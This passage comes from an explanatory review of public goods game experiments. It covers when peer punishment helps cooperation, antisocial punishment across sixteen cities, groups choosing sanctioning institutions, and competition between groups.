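
The elastic net explained 53% of the variation left after always guessing the first-wave average, while the academics' average forecast explained 2%. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model, though the best of the online participants came extremely close.

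The model had an advantage over the academics because it was trained on 150 pairs of these games. The academics were also unpaid and typically spent about half a minute on each forecast. With only 20 test cases, the model's lead over the academics' average is slightly uncertain, and the 95% interval for the difference in error runs from −0.1 to 3.7 points. The result is better evidence that the effects of punishment follow a pattern than that experts are bad at judging them.

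### Why talk mattered most

Alsobay and colleagues tested which features the model relied on by shuffling one feature's values at a time among the 20 test cases and measuring how much the prediction error rose. Shuffling whether players could chat raised the error by 60%, to about 7.2 points, which is worse than guessing the average every time. Shuffling the next most important feature, where the coins started, raised it by 18%. Communication was also the most important feature in the other four models, and the elastic net consistently predicted better results with punishment when players could chat.

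The experiment does not show why punishment works better when players can talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that groups use chat to agree on what each member should contribute and what deserves punishment, which would mean fewer arbitrary or vengeful fines. Players can also use chat to divide up the punishing, so that one free rider does not get five fines while another gets none. These explanations fit the foraging game, where fines changed people's behaviour only when the group could talk.

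Communication can make punishment more effective without making it worthwhile. Groups that can talk may already cooperate so well that fines add little, as results from Janssen and from Cason and Gangadharan suggest. One group of 15 in the first wave instead used the chat to agree to spend all their coins rewarding one another every round. They earned so much more than full cooperation would have brought that the researchers left the game out of their analysis.

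### Longer games and other features

Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that groups that talk can establish a norm early and then seldom need to enforce it. Without chat, groups may have to keep punishing. The advantage of a longer game was smaller when players could see one another's earnings. Players might have lost interest in punishing when they saw that free riders earned more, or they might have used the information to take revenge.

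The finding is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, in which punishment left players better off over 50 rounds although they could not talk. But Alsobay's longest games had 30 rounds, and the model's estimate is an average over many kinds of game. Groups of three with a high return on contributions, like those Gächter's team studied, could be an exception.

Starting players' coins in the common fund, so that they had to withdraw what they wanted to keep, made punishment more beneficial when they could contribute any amount, but less beneficial when they had to contribute all or nothing. Standard theory predicts no difference, because the payoffs are the same wherever the coins start. Letting players reward each other also made punishment more beneficial, whatever the game's other features.

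The number of coins a fine removed for each coin spent hardly affected the model's predictions. This need not contradict Ambrus and Greiner, who found a clear gain in earnings only at a ratio of 1 to 6, because punishers in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments could remove at most 4 coins per coin spent. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may have picked up chance patterns in the first wave.

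### Applying the results elsewhere

The researchers do not offer the model as a guide to policy. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warned of a large gap between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advised policymakers to test a measure by running the same kind of experiment in their own setting.

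The model may not work for different players, even in the same games. Alsobay and colleagues varied the game but drew all their participants from similar online pools, so they consider their estimate of the model's accuracy optimistic. Earlier experiments found that the effect of punishment differs substantially between societies.

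## Why do some people punish cooperators?

In the Indiana experiments, a few players fined people who had shown restraint, probably as misdirected revenge. Economists paid little attention to such cases until Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran one experiment in 16 cities and found them in every city. Their paper, *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, defines antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. In some cities, students punished high contributors about as harshly as free riders, and being able to punish raised cooperation little or not at all.

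### Sixteen cities

To make the cities comparable, Herrmann and colleagues recruited 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and mostly middle-class background. The students played Fehr and Gächter's public goods game in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. In the rounds with punishment, each player could anonymously give each of the others up to ten points. Each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

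The table lists the cities from the least antisocial punishment to the most. Contributions are averages over ten rounds, out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
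| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Without punishment, average contributions were about the same in the eight cities with the least antisocial punishment (8.7 tokens) as in the other eight (8.5). With punishment, they were 15.8 and 10.0. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment raised contributions, but in five of the 16 cities the change was not statistically significant.

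Students in different cities punished free riders about equally hard. In Boston, for example, they spent an average of 2.7 tokens to punish someone who had given at least 11 tokens less than they did. Antisocial punishment varied much more, from very little in Boston to about as much as the punishment of free riders in the cities with the most of it.

Punishment was also expensive. *The Seeds of Success* (Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi, 2023) gives average earnings for three of the cities. When punishment was allowed, earnings rose from 25.6 to 27.9 tokens per round in Boston and fell from 23.3 to 17.0 in Istanbul. Given what the students contributed, punishment of all kinds must have used up about 3 tokens per player per round in Boston and about 7 in Istanbul.

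### How it holds contributions down

Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to contribute less in the rounds with punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). The cities that later had more antisocial punishment already tended to contribute less in the first of these rounds, before anyone had been punished (a correlation of −0.78). High contributions may also reduce antisocial punishment, because a group in which everyone gives 20 tokens has little to quarrel about.

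But the link also holds between groups within the same city. Herrmann and colleagues studied 273 groups, comparing those with similar first-round contributions and allowing for differences between cities. On average, each additional point of antisocial punishment went with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed in later rounds.

Antisocial punishment seems to harm cooperation mainly through its effect on free riders. In most cities, low contributors gave more after others punished them, but they responded much less in cities with a lot of antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.87). They may have seen little point in giving more if high contributors got punished too, or felt less ashamed. *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013) reports that antisocial punishment led the cooperators it targeted to contribute less in only four of the 16 cities.

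Some punishment that counts as antisocial is not hostile to cooperation. Someone who gives 5 tokens and punishes a player who gave 8 may want that player to give more. But the pattern does not depend much on the definition. *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* plots the same contributions against a related measure, "perverse" punishment, and the result looks similar, with a slightly weaker fit.

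### Revenge

Some of this punishment may be blind revenge, as in Indiana. Herrmann and colleagues found that the more punishment players had received in one round, the more they spent on antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities, weaker in two, and too small to distinguish from chance in the other seven.

Sylwester and colleagues point out that some students punished cooperators even in the first round, though rarely. Revenge for earlier punishment cannot explain this. One-round games are a better test. In 2009, Gächter and Herrmann reported that Russian students punished cooperators more than Swiss students did in such games. But in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found very little antisocial punishment in a one-round game with 388 students from the United States, Britain,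 Morocco and Turkey. It was close to zero in Morocco and Turkey and slightly higher in the United States and Britain.

Students in Istanbul had punished cooperators heavily in the ten-round game, so the Turkish result suggests that much of this punishment comes from what happened in earlier rounds. The comparison is not exact, because Weber's students came from a different university and could punish less severely, with at most five points per person and each point removing two tokens instead of three.

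The Russian result does not rule out revenge in a broader sense either. Everyone in these games punishes at the same time, so a low contributor who expects punishment from a high contributor may punish that person pre-emptively.

### Resentment of generous people

Low contributors may resent people whose generosity makes them look bad, which psychologists call "do-gooder derogation". This resentment exists even in the United States, where antisocial punishment is rare. Sylwester and colleagues cite an experiment there in which participants voted to expel both the most selfish members of their group and those who gave a lot and took little.

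Resentment does not fit the way people punish, however. In most of the 16 cities, the most generous players attracted less antisocial punishment than players who gave only a little more than the punisher. If resentment were the main motive, the most generous players should have attracted the most. In a 2003 experiment by Masclet and colleagues, players who could only express disapproval, which cost the target nothing, disapproved of free riders but not of generous players. Generous players became targets only when punishment took money from them, which suggests that the punishers wanted to make them poorer.

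### Competition for relative standing

Punishment usually takes three tokens from the target for each token the punisher spends, so the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target. People who care about their rank might find that worthwhile, but they should lose interest when punishing costs them as much as it costs the target.

Sylwester and colleagues review three experiments that varied the price of punishing, with mixed results. In a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, antisocial punishment disappeared when punishers paid as much as their targets lost. In a similar experiment by Egas and Riedl with Dutch speakers, antisocial punishment made up 28% of all punishment when each token spent took three from the target, about 20% when the fee equalled the loss, and 13% when the fee was three times the loss. In an American experiment by Carpenter, free riders who punished cooperators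 did not respond to the price. Competition for rank may therefore explain some antisocial punishment, but it can't explain why people punish when they lose more than their targets do.

In Muscat, Athens, Samara and Riyadh, where antisocial punishment was high, more than half of the students punished both higher and lower contributors at some point in the ten rounds. Someone competing for rank would do this, but so would someone taking revenge blindly or trying to make everyone behave alike.

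Bryson, Mitchell and Powers propose in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that punishers gain status because others learn not to cross them. In their evolutionary simulations, antisocial punishment spread only if punishing itself benefited the punisher. The simulations assumed that benefit, so they do not show that it is status.

### Distrust of strangers

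In societies where people deal mostly with family and close networks, anonymous partners may seem like outsiders. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in such societies. Bryson and colleagues measured the share of students in each city who gave all 20 tokens in the first round without punishment. They took this as a sign that the students treated strangers as members of their own group. Cities with a larger share of these students had less antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.62). With only 16 cities, the 95% interval runs from about −0.85 to −0.18.

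Distrust alone does not seem to be enough to make people punish cooperators. The Moroccan students in Weber's experiment expected others to contribute only 6.2 tokens, the lowest figure of the four countries, but they hardly ever punished cooperators. Distrust may still make a feud more likely when the game has more than one round.

Revenge has the most direct support of the four motives. But the experiments that varied the price of punishment used American, Swiss and Dutch-speaking participants, so they do not show whether people in Muscat or Athens punish cooperators for the same reasons.

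### Norms, law and the limits of 16 cities

Herrmann and colleagues compared punishment in each city with two national measures. The first measures civic norms by how strongly people in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The second is an index of the rule of law, which covers the courts, the police and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either measure was lower. People also punished free riders more harshly where civic norms were stronger, but the rule of law made no clear difference to how harshly they did so. The researchers conclude that informal punishment works better where formal law enforcement also works, so one does not simply replace the other.

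The analysis covers almost 20,000 opportunities for antisocial punishment, but the 16 cities are in only 15 countries, and each country has one score for norms and one for the rule of law. The researchers treated every group of four as independent, even groups from the same city, which makes the links with national scores look more certain than they are. When the model includes both measures, the estimate for norms is barely twice its standard error.

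Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with lower incomes, less democracy and greater acceptance of hierarchy, traits that tend to occur together. Data from sixteen cities are enough to show that antisocial punishment and low cooperation go together, but not to determine which national trait matters. The influence could also run the other way, and Bryson and colleagues ask whether a tendency to punish cooperators might weaken the rule of law.

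Chengdu and Athens clearly do not fit the idea that democracy explains the pattern. On the ten-point democracy index used in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013), China scores 3.1 and Greece 8.0. Yet punishment raised contributions by 5.9 tokens in Chengdu and did not raise them in Athens. Income does not explain the difference either, since China's income per head was about a fifth of Greece's in 2011.

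One city may not represent China, though. Sylwester and colleagues describe an experiment in Beijing by Wu and colleagues, who used the two-player game from *Winners don't punish*. The option to punish did not raise cooperation there, and students punished much more indiscriminately than Americans had. The result may differ because the experiment used a different game.

### Trust

In theory, punishment could be either more or less effective in a society with little trust. People who distrust one another may contribute only under threat, which would make punishment more useful. But people who trust one another may be more willing to enforce a shared norm, and those they punish may feel guilty instead of angry.

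Balliet and Van Lange tested these predictions by combining 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.77 standard deviations on average, or 0.57 after correcting for studies that seem to be missing because they found no effect. The effect was larger in societies where more people say that most people can be trusted, and this measure of trust alone explained 11% of the variation between results.

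The link between trust and the benefit of punishment has large exceptions. Saudi Arabia had the third-highest trust score, but punishment had no benefit there. Trust scores ranged from 9 in Turkey to 166 in Denmark, and the United States, Britain, Russia and Ukraine all scored between 57 and 61. Yet punishment raised cooperation by 0.81 standard deviations in the United States and 0.70 in Britain, but by only 0.03 in Russia and 0.08 in Ukraine.

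The meta-analysis is also not independent of the 16-city experiment, because ten of its 18 societies are each represented only by one of Herrmann's cities. But a separate comparison by Ellingsen and colleagues in 2012 supports the broader pattern. American and Romanian students cooperated about equally without punishment, but the Romanians often punished cooperators when punishment was allowed.

### Expectations in four countries

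Weber and colleagues measured trust within the game. Students filled in a contribution table, as in the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, to show how they would respond to others' contributions. They also guessed what the others would give, and earned more for accurate guesses. Afterwards, they played one round with punishment.

| Students in | Expected from others, no punishment | Gave, no punishment | Gave, with punishment |
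|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.9 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Britain | 8.7 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Morocco | 6.2 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Turkey | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Punishment raised contributions significantly only in the United States and Britain, although students in Morocco and Turkey punished free riders about as much. American and British students were more likely to expect punishment for free riding.

The share of conditional cooperators was similar in all four countries, which is consistent with earlier work. Across 25 samples, conditional cooperators made up 59% of participants in Western societies and 51% elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. Free riders were more common in the Western samples, at 21% compared with 12% elsewhere.

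Weber and colleagues conclude that countries differ mainly in what people expect from others. That fits Morocco better than Turkey. Turkish students expected nearly as much from others as American and British students did, but contributed clearly less. Students in Morocco and Turkey also reciprocated less, raising their contributions by about 0.29 tokens for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.44 in the United States and Britain. In the researchers' simulation, expectations account for 37% of the gap between these two pairs of countries and willingness to reciprocate for 14%, leaving about half unexplained.

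### The order of the phases

Gürdal and colleagues argue that the 16-city experiment understated what punishment can do in Istanbul. They say that students there played ten rounds without punishment and watched cooperation decay before playing with punishment, and that most of the other cities used the same order. But Bryson and colleagues, who worked on the data with Herrmann, describe the order as random in most cities.

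In 2015, Gürdal's team returned to the same university in Istanbul with 120 students. Half played only with punishment and half only without it.

| Istanbul, average tokens per player | Herrmann: same students, both phases | Gürdal: separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| First-round contribution, no punishment | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| First-round contribution, with punishment | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Contribution over ten rounds, no punishment | 5.4 | 6.1 |
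| Contribution over ten rounds, with punishment | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| Earnings per round, no punishment | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Earnings per round, with punishment | 17.0 | 19.4 |

This time, punishment raised contributions (p = 0.019). The students also contributed more at the start than those in the earlier experiment, as one would expect if the phase without punishment had discouraged the earlier group. But the two experiments took place at least seven years apart and differed in session size, so the order of the phases may not be the only cause of the difference.

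The order of the two conditions also cannot by itself explain why cities differ. Boston students gave 13.0 tokens in their first round without punishment and 16.0 in their first round with it. If they too played without punishment first, that did not keep them from giving more when punishment was introduced.

Even with separate groups, punishment made the Istanbul students poorer. It used up about 7 tokens per player in each round, as in the earlier experiment, and the extra contributions earned less than that. Gürdal and colleagues expect contributions to rise in the same way in Athens, Riyadh, Muscat and three similar cities, but they tested only Istanbul.

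### Can students stand in for a nation?

Researchers use students in these comparisons because students in different countries resemble one another in age and education. That makes it easier to compare countries, but harder to generalize to a whole population. Weber and colleagues estimate that a representative study would need about 1,000 people per country, but their analysis used 80 to 106. Their student samples also differed in family income. About 89% of the Moroccan students said their family's income had been at least average, compared with 42% of the Turkish students.

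At least in Russia, antisocial punishment is also common among non-students. Sylwester and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Gächter and Herrmann that found high levels of it in urban and rural areas and across age groups. But people with a university degree punished cooperators more than others did, so student samples may overstate how common it is there.

Averages can also hide large differences within a city or country. When punishment was allowed in Gürdal's experiment, every Istanbul group that started above 8.75 tokens ended at 12.25 or more, while groups that started low mostly stayed low. In Italy, Bigoni and colleagues found that northerners and southerners were similarly willing to reciprocate, but northerners expected more cooperation from others.

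## Do groups do better with rules they choose themselves?

In most of the punishment experiments so far, the experimenters decided whether players could fine one another, and players could not leave their group. Outside the laboratory, people can often vote on a rule, appoint someone to enforce it or move somewhere else. The Indiana groups that voted for fines did well, but they may have been unusually cooperative to begin with.

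### Three ways to enforce a rule

Peer punishment leaves enforcement to individuals and costs nothing when everyone behaves. In pool punishment, players pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will free ride, and the fund then fines any offenders. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, compare this to a tax that pays for a police force, which costs the same whether there are many offenders or none. The third method is to give an authority the power to fine. The experimenter can hold this power, or the players can give it to one of their members.

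### Moving to a group with sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose between a community with sanctions and one without. Their experiment appeared in *Science* in 2006, and *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes it in detail. The 84 participants, in seven groups of 12, played 30 rounds and chose a community at the start of each one. Each community played its own public goods game, in which members could each contribute up to 20 tokens and split 1.6 times the total equally. In the community with sanctions, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. After each round, everyone saw the contributions and earnings in both communities.

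Only 37% of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round. They contributed more than players in the community without sanctions (12.7 tokens compared with 7.3) but earned less (38.1 compared with 44.4), because they punished heavily. Free riders did especially badly under sanctions, earning 30.2 tokens compared with 49.7 in the other community.

Contributions collapsed in the community without sanctions, and the advantage reversed from the fifth round on, with high contributors in the community with sanctions earning more than free riders in the other. By the last round, 93% of players had chosen the community with sanctions and contributed 19.4 tokens on average, while the few who stayed out gave nothing. About 80% of those who switched to the community with sanctions raised their contributions, and 27% went from giving nothing to giving everything.

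Higher earnings explain why people moved, but not why 63% of newcomers started punishing as soon as they arrived, when they could have contributed and left the punishing to others. Gürerk attributes this to conformity, which cost punishers little money as free riding disappeared. Toward the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who did not.

In follow-up experiments, a community that could only punish did as well as one that could both punish and reward. In a community that could only reward, contributions started fairly high and then fell. When participants saw the results of an earlier session, more of them chose punishment at the start, and they lost less to punishment.

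Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Last-round earnings with sanctions | Last-round earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
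| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |

In five of the seven laboratories, the result met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions did not earn significantly more in the last round. The original players' initial reluctance did not recur in any laboratory, although sanctions again lowered earnings at first. Lo Iacono and colleagues add that Gürdal's team found much the same in Turkey with a similar design. The Istanbul students who earned less because of punishment had only ten rounds with it and could not leave their groups.

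The difference in earnings between the two communities does not measure what sanctions would do for a typical group, because by the last round the community without sanctions had few players, most of them free riders, and anyone alone there earned exactly 40 tokens. The experimenters also never assigned anyone to a community, so the results show that people will move to the community with sanctions and cooperate there, but not whether having chosen it makes them cooperate more.

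### Paying for the police in advance

Traulsen and colleagues offered eight groups of five players both peer and pool punishment. In each round, a player could stay out for a safe €0.40 or join a public goods game and decide whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided them among everyone who had joined, so if all five contributed, each made €1.05. Players could pay €0.50 for "police" before seeing the contributions (pool punishment), or wait and pay €0.50 for each person they wanted to punish (peer punishment). Either way, each player who paid took €1 from each offender.

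For ten rounds, only free riders faced fines, and players used both peer punishment and the police sparingly. For the next 15, players who contributed but did not pay for punishment faced the same fines as free riders. Players then shifted to the police. In the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and a majority never used peer punishment.

Players had a clear reason to keep paying for the police. If the other four pay, refusing saves €0.50 and brings €4 in fines. But when all five contribute and pay, each makes only €0.55, about half of what they could make by cooperating without police. Groups with only the police averaged about €0.51 a round once the rule against non-payers applied, while groups with only peer punishment earned up to €0.79.

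The experimenters, not the players, chose the rule that fined non-payers, although the paper's title says that people prefer pool punishment. Once the rule was introduced, paying for the police was mostly a way to avoid a fine. The high cost is also partly a result of the design. Traulsen and colleagues took their payoffs from a mathematical model they wanted to test, and they note that a cheaper system could have been much more efficient.

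### Giving one person the power to punish

Players who dislike punishing can still support those willing to do it. In Gross, Méder and colleagues' *Building the Leviathan* (2016), peer punishment failed to overcome free riding, but groups sustained cooperation when cooperators who did not want to punish could transfer their punishment power to members who did.

A single punisher can also prevent feuds, though that may not be enough to raise cooperation. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, found that peers often punished cooperators and a central punisher did not, but cooperation was no higher under the central punisher. When information about contributions was moderately unreliable, peer punishment escalated and wasted money but kept cooperation going for longer. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015), in *Information-sensitive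 Leviathans*, let players move between systems and found that a central authority's success depended on how well it could observe contributions and whether it avoided antisocial punishment.

How the punisher is chosen also affects cooperation. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* describes a public goods game that Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman ran with about 1,540 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda. Farmers contributed more when a leader from their own community could sanction them. Grossman and Baldassarri report that farmers who elected their leader contributed more than those whose leader was chosen by lottery. A meta-analysis cited in *Strike one hundred to educate one* found that punishment by peers works better than punishment by a central authority, but the article adds that a central authority works better than peers when group members elect it.

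An election could raise contributions because people obey a leader they regard as legitimate, or because they pick a better leader than a lottery would. Hamman, Weber and Woon found strong evidence of the second effect in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*. Elected leaders secured full contributions, mainly because groups elected generous people and replaced leaders who fell short. In some groups, though, a bare majority used the leader to exploit the other members.

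### When a weak fine replaces restraint

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested an outside rule among people who depend on a real commons. In 1998, they recruited 112 villagers in three areas of Colombia and put them in 14 groups of eight. In each round, each villager chose how many months, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood, knowing that this would damage the local water supply. The group would earn the most if everyone spent one month. At the Nash equilibrium, everyone would spend six months and earn about 24% as much.

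After at least eight rounds without talking, nine groups could talk for three minutes before each round. The other five could not talk, but faced a government rule that limited each villager to one month. Each villager had a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected each round and, if inspected, lost 100 points, worth 100 pesos, for each month over the limit. In theory, even this weak enforcement should have lowered the Nash equilibrium to five months and raised earnings by 73%.

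| Average per villager | Last three rounds before the change | First three rounds after | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months collecting, outside rule | 4.13 | 2.60 | 4.13 |
| Months collecting, talk | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.54 |
| Earnings in pesos, outside rule | 403 | 537 | 366 |
| Earnings in pesos, talk | 369 | 455 | 470 |

The rule worked at first, then stopped working as villagers learned how rarely anyone paid a fine. By the end, they collected as much firewood as before, even though the fine had lowered the most profitable choice for an individual from about 7.7 months of collecting to 5.8 (calculated by adding the published averages). Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule had reduced the villagers' voluntary restraint by about as much as the fine deterred them.

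Economists call this crowding out. Someone who limits their harvest out of concern for the neighbours' water may start to treat overharvesting as something they can pay for once there is a fine. Here the expected fine for an extra month of harvesting was low, at 6.25 points, while a villager whose seven neighbours spent 29 months in total could gain 12 points by going from four months to five. Payments can have a similar effect. Cardenas and colleagues cite a study in which Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site when nobody offered them compensation.

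The evidence for crowding out in Colombia is suggestive but weak. Earnings rose in one of the five regulated groups to 641 pesos a round, nearly the maximum, while earnings in the other four fell from 373 pesos to 296. If inspections happened as often as expected, fines alone account for about 20 of the 37 pesos that the regulated groups lost on average. The experiment also had no groups that continued without either talk or a rule, so some of the late rise in harvesting might have happened without the rule.

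### Does choosing a rule matter in itself?

A group that votes for a rule differs from other groups because it has the rule and because its members wanted it. To find out whether choosing a rule has an effect beyond that of the rule itself, experimenters need to impose the same rule on other groups at random.

*Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues) describes earlier experiments in which groups complied better with rules and fines when they had a say in them. In one, 40 groups of four students played the foraging game. After three rounds, half the groups voted on a harvesting rule, such as waiting 60 seconds or dividing the field into plots. The researchers assigned each of the other groups a rule that a voting group had chosen, so both halves had the same mix of rules. For the next three rounds, members of half the voting groups and half the other groups could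 also fine one another. Cooperation was strongest in groups that had voted and could fine, and it lasted after the researchers removed the fines. It was weakest in groups that could fine but had not chosen their rule.

This design holds the rules constant but doesn't control for whether people liked them. Voting groups got the rule that most members wanted, while the other groups may have got one they thought was foolish. The students also voted only on how to harvest, and the researchers decided who could fine. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman ran a stricter test in 2010. Every group voted on a change in payoffs that removed the temptation to free ride, and a computer then overrode some of the votes at random, so that the researchers could compare people who had wanted the same rule. The change raised cooperation more when the players' own vote had brought it in than when the computer had imposed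 it.

Results from fishery experiments are less consistent. In *TURF Wars* (Brozyna and Walsh, 2019), groups of students who managed a simulated fishery themselves earned 23% more than groups under outside management. But the self-managing groups set their own harvest limits and level of surveillance, so they may have done better because their rules were better. Brozyna and Walsh also cite an experiment by Abatayo and Lynham in which talk improved results, but efficiency did not depend on whether players chose the rules or the experimenters imposed them.

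Voting can also help because it binds the people who would otherwise take too much. In *Cooperating with the future*, a series of groups used the same resource in turn, and each could exhaust it or leave some for the next. When individuals decided alone, a minority of heavy users almost always destroyed it. When the group voted on how much to take, the resource consistently survived, but only if the vote bound everyone. The benefit comes largely from the binding limit, so an outsider who set the same limit might have achieved much of it.

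### Groups that choose badly

Groups that choose their own rules may choose weak ones. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, described by Brozyna and Walsh, players could talk and then vote on enforcement. Strong enforcement should have left them better off, but 80% of players voted for low penalties and little surveillance, and 90% of groups adopted them.

Groups that most need enforcement may be the least likely to vote for it. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) used an initial public goods game to sort people into groups of cooperators and groups of non-cooperators. When the experimenters imposed a demanding rule with high punishments, both kinds of group generally obeyed it and contributed a lot. When groups could vote to change the rules, the non-cooperators did not reach high levels of cooperation.

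Experience can help groups choose better rules, but apparently not by itself. DeCaro and colleagues had 288 students start the foraging game under one of three conditions: no talk or fines, both talk and fines, or fines without talk, which let players abuse the fines. The researchers then prompted half the groups to discuss whether and why to use fines. Among groups that had seen fines abused, those given prompts worked out coordinated penalties and cooperated more, while the rest tended to give up on fines or use them crudely.

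## What does competition between groups do to cooperation?

Most of the groups in the experiments so far had no rivals, so whatever helped their members helped everyone in the game. When groups compete, a person who sacrifices for teammates may harm people in another group, and the harm may exceed the benefit. Soldiers in opposing armies are in this position, and employees of rival companies may be in a milder version of it.

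### The intergroup prisoner's dilemma

In 1992, Gary Bornstein, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, introduced a game of this kind called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. In one example, there are two groups of three players. Each player starts with $3 and a token worth another $2. If a player contributes the token, every member of that player's group (including the contributor) gains $1, and every member of the other group loses $1. The table shows what each player earns when all members of a group make the same choice.

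| | Group B keeps its tokens | Group B contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Group A keeps its tokens | A $5, B $5 | A $2, B $6 |
| Group A contributes | A $6, B $2 | A $3, B $3 |

A contributor gives up $2 and gets back $1, so a selfish player keeps the token. But the contributor's group receives $3 in total for a $2 token, so it does best if all its members contribute, whatever the other group does. The other group loses $3, so each contributed token leaves the six players $2 poorer in total. If both groups do what is best for themselves, everyone earns $3 instead of $5.

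Free riding is therefore good for the six players as a whole. When the same groups play repeatedly, they can reach the $5 outcome in two ways. Each group can hold back as long as the other does, or individual members can gradually learn to free ride until neither group contributes.

In practice, rivalry between groups makes people contribute more. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef (1994) compared an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which contributions affected only the player's own group, with a game in which each group's contributions also hurt a rival group. People cooperated about twice as often in the game with a rival.

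### When rivalry makes everyone better off

Competition can also benefit everyone, if the groups compete at producing something useful. Erev, Bornstein and Galili tested this in 1993 by paying people to pick oranges. People picked fewer oranges when they split their group's pay equally than when they were paid for their own, but competition between groups made up the difference.

*Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems* (Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport, 2001) measured the effect of competition between groups in a public goods game with 48 students. The students played 80 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each student started a round with 50 tokens, and each token contributed returned half a token to every member of the group. In two of the three versions, pairs of groups also competed for a prize of 208 tokens from the experimenters.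 A group's chance of winning was its share of the two groups' total contributions.

| Version | Predicted contribution | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No contest | 0 | Began at about half the tokens, then fell towards 0 |
| Winners split the prize equally | 6.5 | Began at about half the tokens, then settled at about 21 |
| Winners split it in proportion to their contributions | 45.5 | Began at about 36 and stayed high, with a median of about 45 |

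The predictions differ because the two ways of splitting the prize reward contributors differently. A contributor loses half a token on each token contributed, which the prize has to make up for. With an equal split, each winner gets 52 tokens. If everyone contributes 6.5 tokens, one more token raises the group's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth half a token to the contributor. With a proportional split, a player's expected winnings depend only on his or her share of all eight players' contributions, so each player is in effect competing alone for the whole prize, against teammates as well as rivals.

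High contributions under the proportional split are therefore weak evidence of loyalty to a group. The equal split is more informative, because students contributed about three times as much as selfish players would. But Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport ran only one session of each version, and the students in a session kept meeting one another in new groups, so strictly speaking the experiment has one independent observation per version.

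In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) held a contest with no outside prize. Their 192 students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland also played in changing groups of four, with 20 tokens a round and the same return of one half. In the version with competition, the computer compared the earnings of two groups after each round and made the poorer group pay the richer one twice the difference. Contributing a token raised the group's earnings by one token and improved its contest result by two, or half a token per member. This offset the half token the contributor lost by contributing, so a student's earnings no longer depended on how much they contributed.

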